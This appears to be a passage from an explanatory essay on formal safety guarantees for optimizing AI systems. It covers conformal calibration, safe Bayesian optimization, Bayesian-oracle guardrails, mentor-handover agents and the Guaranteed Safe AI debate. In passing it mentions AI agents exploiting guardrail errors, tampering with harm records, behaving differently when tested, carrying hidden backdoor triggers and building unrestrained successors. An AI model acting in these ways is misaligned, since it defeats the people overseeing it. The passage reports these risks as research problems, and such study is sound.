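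Lei and Wasserman use smoothness without knowing L. Their method divides the input space into small cubes and calibrates each cube separately, which guarantees average coverage within each cube for any distribution. They also assume that the distribution of outcomes changes gradually from one input to the next, that the data reach every part of the input space, and that some further regularity conditions hold. Under these assumptions, the largest amount by which the miss rate at any input exceeds α tends to zero as the data grow and the cubes shrink, a property called asymptotic conditional coverage. This result covers the worst input for the actual data set, so with enough data even a search that uses the calibration data can't find an input with a miss rate much above α.

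The theorem gives the rate at which the sets approach the ones a designer would use if the distribution were known. In one typical case, the difference in size shrinks in proportion to (log n / n)^(1/(d+3)). If we ignore the logarithm, halving the difference takes 2^(d+3) times as much data. Lei and Wasserman prove that no method can improve on this rate for all distributions that meet their assumptions. The rate alone doesn't determine how much data is enough for a particular problem, because that also depends on unknown constants.

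| Features (d) | Measurements for a neighbour within 0.1 in every feature | Increase in data needed to halve the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 times |
| 3 | 125 | 64 times |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 8,192 times |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 8.4 million times |

Lei and Wasserman call their sets unsuitable for high-dimensional problems. They hope to do better under the further assumption that only a few features matter. Their result also gives no guarantee at inputs outside the range of the data, which an optimizer may select.

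### A known class of functions

An optimizer can start at an input known to be safe and move outward in small steps, measuring as it goes, so it doesn't need measured neighbours everywhere. Safe Bayesian optimization works this way. Engineers use it, for instance, to tune a robot's controller when a bad setting could damage the robot.

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, models the unknown performance f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After each measurement, the process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x, and σ(x) grows with distance from the measured settings.

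1. Start with a few settings that are known to be safe.
2. For every setting, compute the lower limit μ(x) − b × σ(x), where b is a multiplier.
3. Among the settings whose lower limit is above the safety threshold, try the one that looks most useful.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat. The set of permitted settings usually grows.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain why this can withstand optimization. With a suitable b, the probability is at least 1−δ that f(x) lies within b × σ(x) of μ(x) at every setting in every round. For δ = 5%, the probability that the search ever tries an unsafe setting is at most 5%, even if it compares a million settings in each round. With a separate 95% guarantee for each setting, the probabilities of error could add up across settings.

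The bound assumes that f belongs to a class of functions determined by the Gaussian process and that the norm of f is at most a known number B. The norm measures roughly how large and wiggly a function is. Without measurement noise, the bound holds with b = B.

Suppose the engineer has measured f = 1 at one setting, B is 2, and the process uses the common bell-shaped similarity function with a width and height of 1. At a distance of 0.1 from the measured setting, σ is 0.10, so f is within 0.2 of the predicted value. At a distance of 1, σ is 0.80 and the margin grows to 1.6. If the true norm is 4 instead of 2, the error can be almost twice the stated margin at either distance.

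According to Fiedler and colleagues, all earlier implementations they know of replaced the valid multiplier with a convenient constant, usually 2, which lost the guarantee. In their experiments, functions then went outside the supposed bounds even in fairly easy settings. A valid formula exists, but it requires B, which engineers currently cannot derive from what they usually know about a machine. When B was set too low, the algorithm tried many unsafe settings. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure that such methods are safe in practice.

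One proposed alternative uses the Gaussian process only to choose which inputs to try. For safety, it relies on a Lipschitz bound and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can sometimes obtain from physics or detailed simulations. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the search becomes less efficient but stays safe. The method performed well on synthetic functions.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm of f from data by comparing f with randomly generated functions. This replaces an assumption about B with the assumption that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from one distribution. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the norm of f would then exceed those of all 19 random functions with probability at most 5%. But there is only one true f, so the engineer can't check whether it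 resembles the random ones.

### A prior that contains the truth

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that uses many competing theories of the world. Each theory predicts what the system will observe and how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If one of the theories is true, even if we don't know which, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the true risk. But a large set of theories nearly always includes one that predicts disaster, so the guardrail must ignore theories that fit the data badly without ignoring the true one.

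Bayesian updating gives each theory a posterior probability proportional to its prior times the probability it assigned to the observed data. Bad luck can lower the true theory's posterior, but with probability at least 1−δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the prior. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of this posterior does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a stock price with no expected gain. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could make an expected profit by selling at that point.

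The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its risk estimate for an action is the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts. If c is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the guardrail keeps the true theory in every round, so the estimate is at least as high as the true risk for every action. The data need not be independent, and the agent may choose its actions using everything observed so far.

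Suppose there are 20 theories, each with a prior of 5%, and δ is 5%. The fraction c must then be just below 0.25%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm from an action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.6% | 2% |
| C | 0.3% | 60% |
| The other 17 combined | 0.1% | Any |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 0.5%. The guardrail keeps A, B and C, so its estimate is 60% and it blocks the action. If more data reduced C's posterior to 0.2%, the guardrail would drop C and the estimate would fall to 2%.

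The guarantee weakens quickly if the prior is wrong. With the same c, a true theory whose prior is 0.5% instead of 5% could have up to a 50% chance of dropping off the list. If its prior is 0.25% or less, the theorem guarantees nothing. If the true theory is missing altogether, more data don't help, because the theory that best fits past cases may be wrong about the agent's next action.

Adding more theories brings back the difficulty in the impossibility proof. A theory may agree with A about everything observed so far but predict that one untried action is disastrous. The data cannot favor A over this theory until someone tries that action. If the theory's prior is high enough to keep it on the list, the guardrail blocks the action; otherwise, the guarantee doesn't cover the case in which the theory is true.

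Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten options up to 25 times. Too high a reward caused an explosion, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The prior contained all 1,024 possible reward rules, including the true one. With a small c, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when c was near 1 because the guardrail blocked few actions. The threshold for blocking also matters. If it allows actions with a 10% chance of an explosion, an agent that takes 25 of them dies with probability 93%, even if the guardrail knows the exact risk.

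The theories must also define harm correctly. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the system records it. They make the same predictions until the recording fails, and after that the wrong theory fits the data better. For a small enough c, both stay on the list until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could therefore try to block the first attempt at tampering. A practical version would estimate all these probabilities with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors.

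### When to hand over to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose prior covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent normally takes the action it predicts will earn the most reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a reward of −M, where M is large, so an agent that has always received good rewards has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. The agent also predicts its value, which is an average of future rewards that counts earlier ones more. If this value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, either a person or an AI policy, chooses the action instead. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

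If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −M forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (M+1)p. It therefore hands over once p reaches 2/(M+1), which is 0.2% for M = 999.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the history of actions and observations, such as an attempt to disable a backup system. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

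M ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, then the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The argument goes as follows.

1. The prior includes environments that behave normally until E first happens and then give a reward of −M forever.
2. No data from before E count against these environments, because until then their predictions are the same as those of the normal ones.
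3. If E is simple, these environments have enough weight to pull the predicted value of any action that triggers E down to −1 or below.
4. The optimizing policy acts only when its best action has a predicted value above −1, so it doesn't choose an action that triggers E.

In the theorem, the unobserved disasters from the impossibility proof thus become a reason for caution. Its proof requires the prior to include the pessimistic environments, but not the true one. Like a cap on the likelihood ratio, the guarantee is relative to a trusted policy. It doesn't bound harm from events that mentors cause or from disasters too complex for the chosen M.

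Each extra bit of complexity doubles the required M. If a developer underestimates K(E) by 10 bits, M is too small by a factor of about 1,000, and the theorem no longer covers E. Protecting against an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an M of at least about 10³⁰.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. This result and their limit on the expected number of safety handovers do require the true environment to be in the prior. The limit is M/(1−γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards and w is the true environment's prior weight. For M = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about 6.9 million steps. For M = 10³⁰, the limit is too large to be useful, although the actual number of handovers could be much lower.

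The agent is an idealization that no computer can run exactly. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid beneficial results that no mentor has achieved. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor that lacks its restraint and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

### A verified model of the world

Priors over all computable environments are too large for anyone to inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing the assumptions down in an explicit model. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that, in the world model, the outputs meet the specification.

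Suppose an AI system plans the output of a country's power plants. The world model gives the possible range of demand and describes how power lines heat up, and the specification requires that no line exceed 90°C. The verifier accepts a plan only with a proof that no line will exceed 90°C at any level of demand in the range. Because the proof is about the exact plan the system chose, it holds regardless of how many plans the system searched or whether anyone understands how the system works.

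Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws rank higher still. Specifications that hold in every possible world, and so need no world model, are at the top.

If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. The bound also requires ε to hold in the situations the optimizer brings about. The error margin failed to do so in the earlier example of the vehicle that crossed a boundary.

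*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by proposal co-author Nora Ammann, argues that the model doesn't have to be precise as long as reality stays within the range it allows. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. A monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps. Wider ranges are more likely to include the truth, but fewer plans can be proved safe under them, just as wider prediction sets rule out fewer outcomes.

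### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine specific threats directly, and adds that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

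Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies in the comments on Ammann's post that the AI model supplies a proof with each solution and a small program checks the proof, so the proposal doesn't involve verifying the model itself. On machines that synthesize DNA, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the machine would only need to check each sequence against a list that a biosafety board has approved. That property is much easier to prove, but the board must still decide which sequences are safe.

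Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains. One commenter objects that advocates call the approach important because of the dangers of general AI, but use these narrow areas to argue that it is feasible. The objection is a serious one for agents that negotiate, persuade or run a business, because a model of their surroundings would have to include human behavior.

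The largest attempt to put the idea into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme funded by the British government research agency ARIA, has since narrowed its aims. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI systems for this work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had gone to verification tools instead, and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in 2027.

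Software is a favorable case because its rules are known much more exactly than those of the physical world. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. AI can make such proofs much easier to produce. But as proofs become easier, Ammann notes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people must still check. The programme's director and its critics largely agree on this point.

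### Is measured reliability enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in capable AI systems. Test results carry over only if the inputs in deployment resemble the test inputs, and powerful AI will create new situations. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Omohundro goes further and says that any complex system without a safety proof is likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit every weakness.

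The impossibility theorem supports part of this argument, because it shows that some assumption about untested cases is necessary. But it doesn't establish which assumption to make, and a verified world model is only one option.

One objection is that the theorem's worst cases are unrealistic. No real drug lowers blood pressure by 500 mmHg for patients with one exact combination of age and weight and works normally for everyone else. People rely on aircraft and medicines because they have good records, even though their makers never ruled out such cases. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a record can be informative. They say that if a car drives a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly too generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the distance without a failure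 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is below three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the conditions could change if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

Worst cases are more realistic in some fields than in others. The effect of a drug usually changes gradually with the dose, but a single string of characters can crash a program. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite work on backdoors, hidden triggers that completely change a model's behavior and can be practically impossible to detect without knowing them. A model with a backdoor closely resembles the distribution Q in the impossibility proof. The trigger's rarity gives little protection if an attacker knows the trigger or an optimizer has information that leads to it.

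Measured reliability can still be enough if the measurements include the optimizer, as when a laboratory calibrates on the molecules its search selects from extra pools. This works when the next search resembles the earlier ones and the laboratory can tolerate some failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one search in a million ends in disaster, it would need about three million searches with no disasters. Nobody can collect such a record for a new kind of agent or for a disaster that can happen only once.

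Safety claims about those cases must rest on assumptions about how the world works, and researchers still disagree about whether anyone can justify strong enough assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behavior may have to trade accuracy for interpretability, and suggest allowing for every way people might plausibly act. Hatfield-Dodds's critique applies to this suggestion too, because someone must still show that the list of plausible actions is complete.
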